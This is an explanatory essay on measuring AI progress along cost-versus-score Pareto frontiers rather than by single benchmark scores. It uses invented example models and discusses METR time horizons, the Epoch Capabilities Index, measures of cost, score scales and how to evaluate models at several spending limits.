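# Measuring AI progress along Pareto frontiers instead of by single scores

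## What a Pareto frontier shows that one score hides

A Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other available option beats on every property at once. The term, named after Vilfredo Pareto, comes from economics. Engineers also use it when improving one property worsens another, as when making a beam stronger also makes it heavier. In artificial intelligence (AI), the options are AI systems or different settings of one system, and the usual properties are test performance and running cost. Companies and newspapers more often report AI progress as a single score for a model, without saying what anyone spent or gave up to reach it.

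Such a score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the system gets right.

### Six invented models

Suppose four models were on sale last year and two more went on sale this year. The figures are fictional.

| Model | On sale since | Cost per task | Score | Models that dominated it last year | Models that dominate it this year |
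|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | last year | $1 | 40% | none | E |
| B | last year | $10 | 60% | none | none |
| C | last year | $5 | 45% | none | E |
| D | last year | $12 | 55% | B | B, E |
| E | this year | $1 | 55% | – | none |
| F | this year | $100 | 75% | – | none |

One model dominates another when it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a study of what it costs to run models on benchmarks, uses this definition. B dominates D because it costs less and scores higher. E also dominates D because it gets the same score at a twelfth of the cost. A buyer who cares only about cost and score has no reason to choose a dominated model, and the remaining models form the frontier. From cheapest to most expensive, last year's frontier was A, C and B, and this year's is E, B and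 F.

A model can be on the frontier without being good value. Last year, C cost five times as much as A and scored only five points more. It stayed on the frontier because no model costing $5 or less scored higher.

How much did AI improve over the year? The table supports at least four answers.

| Measure | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record: highest score at any cost | 60% (B) | 75% (F) | up 15 points |
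| Fixed-budget score: highest score for $10 or less | 60% (B) | 60% (B) | none |
| Fixed-score price: lowest cost of reaching 55% | $10 (B) | $1 (E) | down tenfold |
| Record cost: cost of running the record holder | $10 (B) | $100 (F) | up tenfold |

All four are true. A laboratory with a large budget saw a large advance, a firm that could pay $10 and wanted the best answers saw none, and a firm content with 55% saw its cost fall by 90%. The measured progress also depends on which budget or target score is chosen. The best score available for $1 rose from 40% to 55%, while the price of reaching 60% stayed at $10. Real models show the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that a given score became roughly five to ten times cheaper to reach each year, while the cost of running the best model rose.

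Dividing score by cost gives a single number, but it can rank models misleadingly. E scores 55 points per dollar, B scores 6 and F scores 0.75. D scores about 4.6, so a model that nobody should buy ranks above F, the only one that reaches 75%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against such ratios because they can favour a cheap system that falls below the accuracy a user needs. The frontier keeps score and cost separate, so users can apply their own limits to each. A firm that needs at least 60% and can pay at most $50 has one choice, B.

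### Why a model has more than one score

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the companies that run them usually charge by the token. More tokens mean more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. The number of tokens per task has grown a great deal with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's first, o1 (2024), which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The price per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a task. If a model's price per token is half that of another but it writes ten times as many tokens, it costs five times as much per task.

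Users can often choose how much a model writes or how many attempts it makes, and its score changes with that choice. In a 2026 review of ways to measure capability, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats each model as a curve, s(x), which gives the score the model reaches when someone spends x in money, tokens or time on running it. Each of the six invented models is shown at one point on its curve. If F scored 65% with a limit of $10 per task, B would drop off the frontier, even though nobody had released a new model.

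### Two widely used single numbers

METR also publishes what may be the most famous single number in the field, the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, in human working time. METR finds out how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying specialists in software, machine learning or computer security to do it. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

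The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures how hard a task is, and that a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The model also doesn't succeed half the time at every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

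*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. The Claude estimate was very loose, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and its doubling time at about 3.6 months.

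The other number addresses a different problem, which is that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% five years later. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores cannot go much above 93% and the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Researchers then switch to a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

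The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to join them up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks in it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The calculation borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

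C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a gentle slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a steep slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

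Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(p/(1−p))/α, where p is the score, and this puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale. For 59% on WeirdML, the logarithm is 0.364, and dividing it by an α of 0.08 adds about 4.5 to the difficulty. For 72% on ARC-AGI, the logarithm is 0.944, and dividing it by an α of 0.21 also adds about 4.5. Both scores correspond to a capability of roughly 150.

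A statistical fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the whole table of scores. Models that took several benchmarks allow the fit to put those benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit rates the second as harder. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty, for example, would not change the predictions. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch estimates that, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

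### The case for one number

A single score ranks all models from any year on one list, but a frontier leaves some pairs unranked. Neither E nor B dominates the other, for example, so ranking them requires a buyer to decide whether five more points are worth nine more dollars.

Forecasters can plot such a list against release dates and extend the trend. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, acknowledges the influence of METR's chart and quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A change in the trend's slope can also serve as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the Epoch index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

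Models that are good at one thing also tend to be good at others, which is evidence that a single score captures something real. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models, on a measure where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 for pairs from different subject areas. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, compared its combined score with METR's separately measured time horizons. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data to test.

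A cost axis adds little when a score hardly depends on spending. METR argues in its review that if the score curve flattens early, the raw score at any reasonable budget is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models with growing token budgets on several benchmarks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, for example, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written, and helps little where such feedback is weak.

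### The case against it

The best-known form of the objection to ranking by score alone comes from programming, where solutions are easy to check. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, July 2024) re-examined AI agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. It re-ran LDB, LATS and Reflexion, three agents with high reported scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. These agents wrapped a model in elaborate procedures for debugging its code, exploring alternatives or reflecting on failures.

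Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines. One baseline asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests that came with the problem. Another, called warming, did the same but raised the randomness of the model's output with each attempt. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that proposed these agents had presented cost as a main result, and researchers had come to credit planning and reflection for gains that repeated attempts could match.

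Retrying works well on HumanEval because the example tests show when to stop, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed that the elaborate methods might be worth their cost on harder problems. The models they used are also long out of date. Their central argument doesn't depend on either point. If retrying can raise a score, a higher score doesn't by itself show that anyone has found a better method. They cite AlphaCode, a programming system that went from solving close to 0% of problems without retries to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million.

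Later work found that the most expensive runs were often no more accurate than cheaper ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the frontier, and the most expensive run was on it for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap model, was on it for seven.

Time horizons also depend on the token budget. On AISI's computer-security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14, so a horizon quoted without its budget is incomplete. The Epoch index also leaves out cost. As *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, Epoch publishes one value per model and uses the model's best score on each benchmark. The index therefore doesn't distinguish cheap from expensive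 settings of the same model. Such an index would rank F first without showing its $100 cost.

A single score can leave out more than cost. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's abilities, and say they assumed one for simplicity. When they used each model's overall capability to predict its benchmark scores, several Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A single score can also leave out judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, though METR rated the newest models far closer to its standard than models from a year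 earlier.

A further objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees on a thermometer. On this view, benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Time horizons have the same weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

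In the invented data, E beats A by 15 points at the bottom of the price range, and F beats B by 15 points at the top. On the logit scale, the ln(p/(1−p)) of the Epoch formula, the gaps are 0.61 and 0.69. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the two advances were equal. Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on which score is higher and which cost is lower. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order gives the same frontiers, A, C, B and then E, B, F. It also leaves unchanged the standstill at $10, the tenfold fall in the price of 55% and the tenfold rise in the record cost. Of the four statements about the year, only the 15-point rise in the record depends on the scale, and that is the one a headline would report. Condensing the frontier into one figure, such as its hypervolume (the area of outcomes it dominates), brings the problem back.

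## Choosing what to put on the axes

Rescaling an axis doesn't change which systems are on the frontier, but replacing one measure with another can. "Cost", for example, can mean the price per token, the number of tokens used, the total price of a task, the amount of computation or the electricity consumed. The order of two models can depend on which of these is used.

### Five measures of cost

Two more invented models, G and H, both solve a certain task. G costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens, so the task costs $10 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = $0.01. H costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens, so the task costs $0.04.

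Suppose also that G uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to process each token and H uses 5 billion. A standard estimate is two floating-point operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose too that G's chips do 200 billion operations per joule of energy and H's do 400 billion.

| Measure | Question | G | H | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
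| List price | What does the company charge per million tokens? | $10 | $2 | H |
| Tokens per task | How much does the model read and write? | 1,000 | 20,000 | G |
| Price per task | What does a buyer pay? | $0.01 | $0.04 | G |
| Operations per task | How much computation does the method need? | 200 trillion | 200 trillion | equal |
| Energy per task | How much electricity does it take? | 1,000 joules | 500 joules | H |

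Real models behave like G and H. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on a competition mathematics problem that both solved. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens and Gemini generated 12,335, so although Gemini's list price was 78% lower, its answer cost about $0.04 and GPT-5.2's about $0.01. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons. Leaving out the cost of the models' hidden reasoning removed 70% of these reversals. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study found reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons.

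List prices also differ by type of token, so counting all tokens equally can make a cost estimate badly wrong. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) records that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for input stored from an earlier request, and $50 for output. These differences matter most for agents, which resend their growing history to the model at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the spending of a programming agent at the prices of the Kimi K3 model. With the model on low effort, stored input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

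List prices also can't distinguish between reasoning-effort settings of the same model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that all the reasoning-effort settings of GPT-5.6 have the same token price. On a list-price axis, they would all appear at the same cost, however many tokens each one generates.

Token counts don't depend on prices, but the same text can produce different counts because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Anthropic said that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price per token stayed the same, and *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) found that users' costs rose by 12–27%, except on short prompts. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that the same queries took twice as many input tokens on one small Qwen model as on OpenAI's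 models.

How much the tokenizer affects token counts depends on the text. *OckBench* (2025) ran several companies' tokenizers over one model's complete answers, including its reasoning, and the totals differed by at most 10%. Differences as large as those Chen and colleagues found must therefore come mainly from how much the models write. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) sets out a general principle from research on predicting text that researchers can't compare quantities per token across tokenizers, but can compare quantities per unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They can therefore compare quantities per task.

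Price per task is the natural choice for a buyer, but it takes care to measure. In Moon's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 at its default setting on 30 competition problems, calls cost a median of $0.04, a mean of $0.07 and a maximum of $0.53. The bill for thousands of calls depends on the mean, so the median would understate it. The mean also needs to include failures, which often cost more than successes. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora et al., 2025) found that 97% of the models tested used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

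Prucs and colleagues put floating-point operations on the cost axis, which suits the question of whether methods have improved. They started from the two-operations rule and corrected it in several ways. They included some of the work of relating tokens to one another that the rule leaves out, and this work grows with the square of the text's length. They also counted only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token and tended to lead the frontier. The calculation requires knowing a model's internal design, so they could make it only for open models.

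An energy axis suits questions about power supply or emissions. Energy use depends on the efficiency of the model, the chips and the data centre, so moving an unchanged model to newer chips can shift the frontier and register as progress. The same move wouldn't shift a frontier that measures the number of operations instead.

### What a price includes besides resources

If a task costs a company $0.02 to run, the company might charge $0.04 for it. If it cuts the price to $0.01 to win customers, a frontier that plots price may move by a factor of four even though the model, the chips and the electricity have not changed. The company is now subsidising each task, so the frontier partly measures how much money it is willing to lose.

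The relation between revenue and resources can change quickly even without a price war. According to Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. The ratio doesn't measure profit per token, because computing and infrastructure spending covers more than serving customers, but its fall suggests that list prices are an unreliable guide to resource use.

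Discounts and surcharges also change the price of using a model. *Science Prediction Universe* lists off-peak rates for DeepSeek's model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it lists rates that double for input and rise by half for output once a request passes 272,000 tokens. The price can also depend on who runs the model. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark based on a cooking game, used a Qwen model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. The bill was higher than expected from list prices because OpenRouter may send requests to more expensive providers.

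Price is still a suitable axis for buyers, who have to pay it whatever the reason for it. A buyer choosing between AI and human labour might even divide it by what a person would charge. But a fall in price is weak evidence of better technology unless something else, such as an estimate of operations, supports the same conclusion. Nor is a fall in price evidence that total use has fallen. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models has risen.

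### The same progress on five score scales

The score axis raises a different problem because the shape of progress depends on the scale. For example, an invented model series might have a 50% time horizon that grows fivefold every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. On METR's S-shaped curve of success rate against task length, each fivefold rise in the horizon therefore multiplies the odds of success on any given task by four. The invented series would then have the following results on tasks that take a person one hour. "Nines" is log₁₀(1/error), so 90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

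| Year | 50% time horizon | Success | Error rate | Logit | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 minutes | 20% | 80% | −1.39 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5 hours | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 25 hours | 94.1% | 5.9% | 2.77 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 125 hours | 98.5% | 1.5% | 4.16 | 1.81 |

Measured in percentage points, progress slows sharply, with yearly gains of 30, 30, 14 and 4. On the logit scale it is steady, at 1.39 a year. The horizon lengthens by 48 minutes in the first year and by 100 hours in the last, and the error rate falls by 38% in the first year and by 74% in the last, so progress speeds up on both of these measures. A journalist could therefore accurately report a slowdown, steady progress or an acceleration, depending on the measure.

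Most scores have no natural unit that would settle which scale is right. A percentage point on a benchmark is a share of the tasks its designer chose to include, so the size of a gain depends partly on that choice. If 60 of 100 problems depend on one technique, a model that learns it may gain 60 points, but the same model would have gained only five if the designer had included five such problems.

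More elaborate scales still depend on an assumption about which advances are equal. On a logit scale, going from 50% to 80% is as large an advance as going from 80% to 94.1%, but a different S-shaped curve would space the steps differently. Time horizons have a real unit, the minute, but if capability were proportional to the horizon, each yearly advance in the table would exceed all previous progress combined. That seems an odd description of a series that could already complete most one-hour tasks.

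But a unit can be natural for a particular purpose. If a firm earns $1 for every customer query its software resolves, each percentage point of resolution rate is worth the same amount. An engineer who needs a thousand steps in a row to succeed benefits far more from raising the per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% than from 50% to 60%. The choice of scale reflects what somebody values, so whoever makes it should give a reason.

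### Do cheap models catch up?

Fogelson and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. They ask whether developers on a small fixed budget will eventually match those whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective training compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows for both, but it grows faster for the big spenders. In their formula, P(C) is the performance that compute C produces, and the gap after t years is

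gap = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), with b > a > 1.

C₀ is the compute both start with. For their projections, Fogelson and colleagues assume that chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year, algorithms by 2.8 and the big spenders' budgets by 3. Multiplying the first two factors gives an a of about 3.8, and multiplying all three gives a b of about 11.4.

The first result covers every bounded measure, meaning one with a ceiling, such as a percentage. If such a measure P never falls as compute rises, the gap always shrinks to zero in the long run. This is because both developers' compute grows without limit, so both performance curves approach the same least upper bound, even if one climbs much faster than the other.

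For a measure without a ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues add the mild condition that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. The gap then closes if and only if P grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C tends to zero.

Three cases show why the boundary falls there. If P is log C, the gap is t × (log b − log a), which grows by about 1.1 every year at the assumed rates (logarithms are natural). If P is log log C, the gap settles at log(log b/log a), or about 0.6. If P is the square root of log log C, the gap closes. Very few useful measures grow that slowly. Squaring the compute, from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² operations, adds only 0.69 to log log C.

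A measure with a ceiling often has a close relative without one. Accuracy and the number of nines are such a pair. Fogelson and colleagues start from the scaling laws for language models, in which the avoidable part of a model's prediction error per token, L, falls as a power of compute: L = A × C^(−α). If a task needs T tokens in a row to be right, accuracy is about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is then about LT, and

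log(1/error) ≈ α log C − log(AT).

So the number of nines rises linearly with log C and has no ceiling. Suppose a cheap model and an expensive one both start at 90%, and the error rate falls tenfold every ten years for the cheap model and every five years for the expensive one.

| Year | Cheap model | Expensive model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | none | none |
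| 10 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 1 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.999% | 0.099 points | 2 |
| 30 | 99.99% | 99.99999% | 0.00999 points | 3 |

After year 10, the cheap model gets closer to the expensive one in accuracy but falls further behind in nines. Someone who asks the models a fixed number of separate questions will soon hardly notice a difference, while someone who chains steps together will notice a growing one. If a single failure ruins the job, a model can run about 0.69/error steps before its chance of success drops to 50%. In year 10 that is about 69 steps for the cheap model and 693 for the expensive one, and in year 20 it is about 693 and 69,000. Fogelson and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why time horizons can grow without limit while success on any fixed task can't.

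Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so by win rate against humans, the engines that run on one have caught up with the strongest engines. The strongest engines may still be improving against one another. Similarly, the rate at which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, but the harm from each incident may have no upper limit.

The theorem applies to the long run and doesn't specify when the gap will close. On a bounded measure, the gap usually widens first, and Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that this phase could last long enough to matter for regulation. They also assume that low-budget developers keep benefiting from progress elsewhere. If leading companies keep their discoveries secret, catching up takes longer, but the result still holds as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. Their framework doesn't cover winner-takes-all contests, where even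 a tiny lead can bring the whole reward.

When cheap models close in on expensive ones on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, that alone is poor evidence that they are catching up in a way that matters, because scores are capped at 100% and the gap must eventually narrow. An analyst would need to check whether the gap also narrows when measured in nines of reliability, task length or money earned.

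### Why more axes make the frontier less useful

Including all of these candidates has a drawback, because each new axis makes it harder for one system to dominate another. Apart from exact ties, adding an axis can put systems on the frontier but can never take any off. In the earlier example, B and E dominate D. If D were the fastest of the six models, adding a speed axis would return it to the frontier, so a company selling D would have an incentive to add one.

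The effect is large even when the properties are random. Suppose 100 systems have random, unrelated costs and scores. If we order them from cheapest to most expensive, the tenth is on the frontier if it has the best score of the first ten, which has a 1/10 chance. Adding the chances for all 100 systems gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, so about 5.2 systems are on the frontier on average.

With three axes, we can again sort the systems by cost. The tenth system is on the frontier if none of the nine cheaper ones dominates it on the other two axes. Among ten random systems, on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 are undominated on two axes, so the tenth has a 2.9/10 chance of being on the frontier. Adding up these chances for all 100 systems gives about 14.3. The same method gives about 28 systems on four axes and 44 on five.

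*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that among n systems with independent properties, hardly any are dominated once there are more than about 2 × log₂(n) axes. For 100 systems, that is about 13 axes. One random system beats another on all 13 with a probability of 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192. There are 9,900 ways to pick a first and a second system out of 100, so on average only about one such pair exists. Practically every system is then on the frontier, so being on it no longer helps anyone choose.

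Real properties aren't independent, which affects how many systems a new axis adds to the frontier. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a second benchmark usually adds fewer systems than a random axis would. Better systems tend to cost more, so a cost axis adds more systems than a random one. If every better system costs more, all 100 systems are on the frontier with just those two axes.

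### Choosing few axes in advance

The choice of axes should start from a decision that somebody has to make. A property should have an axis if that person would accept a worse result on another property to improve it. Most decisions need two or three axes. A buyer might need price per task and accuracy, while a researcher studying algorithms might need operations per task and accuracy.

An axis should measure an outcome rather than the factors that determine it. Price per task already reflects the token price and the number of tokens used. If all three had their own axes, H would be on the frontier because of its low token price, even though it costs four times as much as G to solve the same task.

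Fixed requirements work better as filters than as axes. If a firm needs an answer within ten seconds and gains nothing from a faster one, it can remove the systems that take longer and compare the rest on cost and score. Benchmarks that rank models in nearly the same order can share one axis if the analyst first decides how much each benchmark counts.

A useful check is to compare the number of systems on the frontier with the number expected by chance. If ten systems had independent random scores on two axes, an average of 2.9 of them would be on the frontier, so being on it means less in a small comparison than in a large one.

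Analysts should write down their choices before they see the results, because axes chosen afterwards can make almost any system look good. These choices include the score scale, the date of the prices, and how to treat discounts and failed attempts. For the study of Claude Sonnet 5, Moon fixed the prompts, marking rules, cost accounting and statistical analysis in advance. Moon planned to report a 99th-percentile cost only for tests with at least 100 different problems. The main test had 30, so Moon left that figure out, although the software could have calculated it.

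## Measuring a score at many levels of spending

An evaluator who plots score against cost must also decide how much each model may spend. Most evaluations set one spending limit, so they measure only one point on each model's score curve. If the limit is low, a model can drop off the frontier because the evaluator stopped it too soon.

Spending more lets a model reason for longer, test its work, fix mistakes or start again. This matters most on long tasks. In software engineering and computer security, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks took millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model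 completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose a range of budgets, from one at which the model solves almost nothing to one well above normal use. It makes sense to increase the budget by a constant factor at each step, because in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. The top of the range matters too, because about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

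The second step is to run every task several times. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tried 432 configurations of an agent on each of four scientific tasks, running each combination five times. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished in time and others didn't. They concluded that a reliable comparison takes about five runs.

The third step is to give each run the highest limit and record what it had spent when it first succeeded. The score at any lower limit t is then the average

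S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t].

N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i (1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task), and κᵢ is how much the run had spent when it first reached that score. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an evaluator tests two more invented models, J and its successor K, on four tasks with a limit of $100 per run. Each run stops when it succeeds.

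| Task | Spending at first success, J | Spending at first success, K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2, $3, $3, $4, $6 | $2, $3, $3, $4, $6 |
| 2 | $5, $8, $9, $12, $20 | $5, $8, $9, $12, $20 |
| 3 | $15, $40, $40, $70, one failure | $15, $30, $40, $45, $70 |
| 4 | $90, four failures | $50, $60, $80, $90, one failure |

Counting the successes at or below each limit gives the two curves.

| Limit per run | J's score | K's score | J's cost per success |
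|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | 5% | $40 |
| $5 | 25% | 25% | $18 |
| $10 | 40% | 40% | $20 |
| $20 | 55% | 55% | $24 |
| $50 | 65% | 75% | $40 |
| $100 | 75% | 95% | $55 |

The last column shows the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposed this measure, and AISI suggests setting the budget where the cost per success is lowest. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for runs that are unlikely to succeed, but it can understate what a model can do. For example, J's cost per success is lowest at a budget of $5, where J succeeds in only a quarter of its runs.

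The final step is to check whether the curve is still rising at the highest limit. If it is, the score there is only a lower bound. AISI's test compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

slope = (S(limit) − S(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

J's slope is (75 − 65)/0.301, or about 33 points per tenfold increase in spending, so J might well solve more with $200. AISI counts a slope below 1 point as nearly flat, but chance can easily move a result across that threshold. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one extra success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, and two give 1.3.

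Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, instead compare the same tasks at neighbouring budgets and test whether the average gain is too large to be due to chance. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the gains passed this test up to 112,000 tokens, but the gain from 112,000 to 128,000 did not, so they call 112,000 the plateau. A test with fewer tasks has less power to detect gains and would tend to find a plateau earlier, so an evaluator should also report how large a gain the data cannot rule out.

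### Why the limit has to be imposed

Comparing runs by what they happened to spend can't replace the procedure, because it doesn't show whether forcing an agent to spend more would help. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between score and the share of the budget used, among runs with the same agent and model. That correlation could arise because agents carry on when their search is going well.

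Long runs can be used to calculate scores at lower spending limits, as in the example, if the agent doesn't know its limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) did this with 39 hacking challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% with a limit of $2.10, and would have solved 76.1% with each run stopped at $0.80.

An agent might work differently if it knows it has only $0.80 to spend. METR argues that evaluators should ideally tell agents their budget, which requires a separate set of runs for each budget. Nobody yet knows how much difference telling them makes. Separate runs are the better measurement for a buyer who will set a budget and tell the agent what it is.

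### What larger budgets added

AISI applied the procedure to up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in the study behind *More compute, more capability*, with five runs per task in each condition. The limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens. On five of the benchmarks, AISI compared the limits other evaluators usually set with much larger ones. The last column of the table below converts each gain to a common rate.

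| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
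| HealthBench | medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on HealthBench and TerminalBench were small for different reasons. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by only 37%, and the rate of gain was closer to FrontierMath's, although an estimate from such a narrow range of budgets is rough. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens.

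The "usual" limits for the two software benchmarks are also generous. Other evaluators limit hours or turns on these benchmarks. AISI converted those limits into ranges of tokens, and the table uses the top of each range. The bottom is below 1 million tokens for both. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

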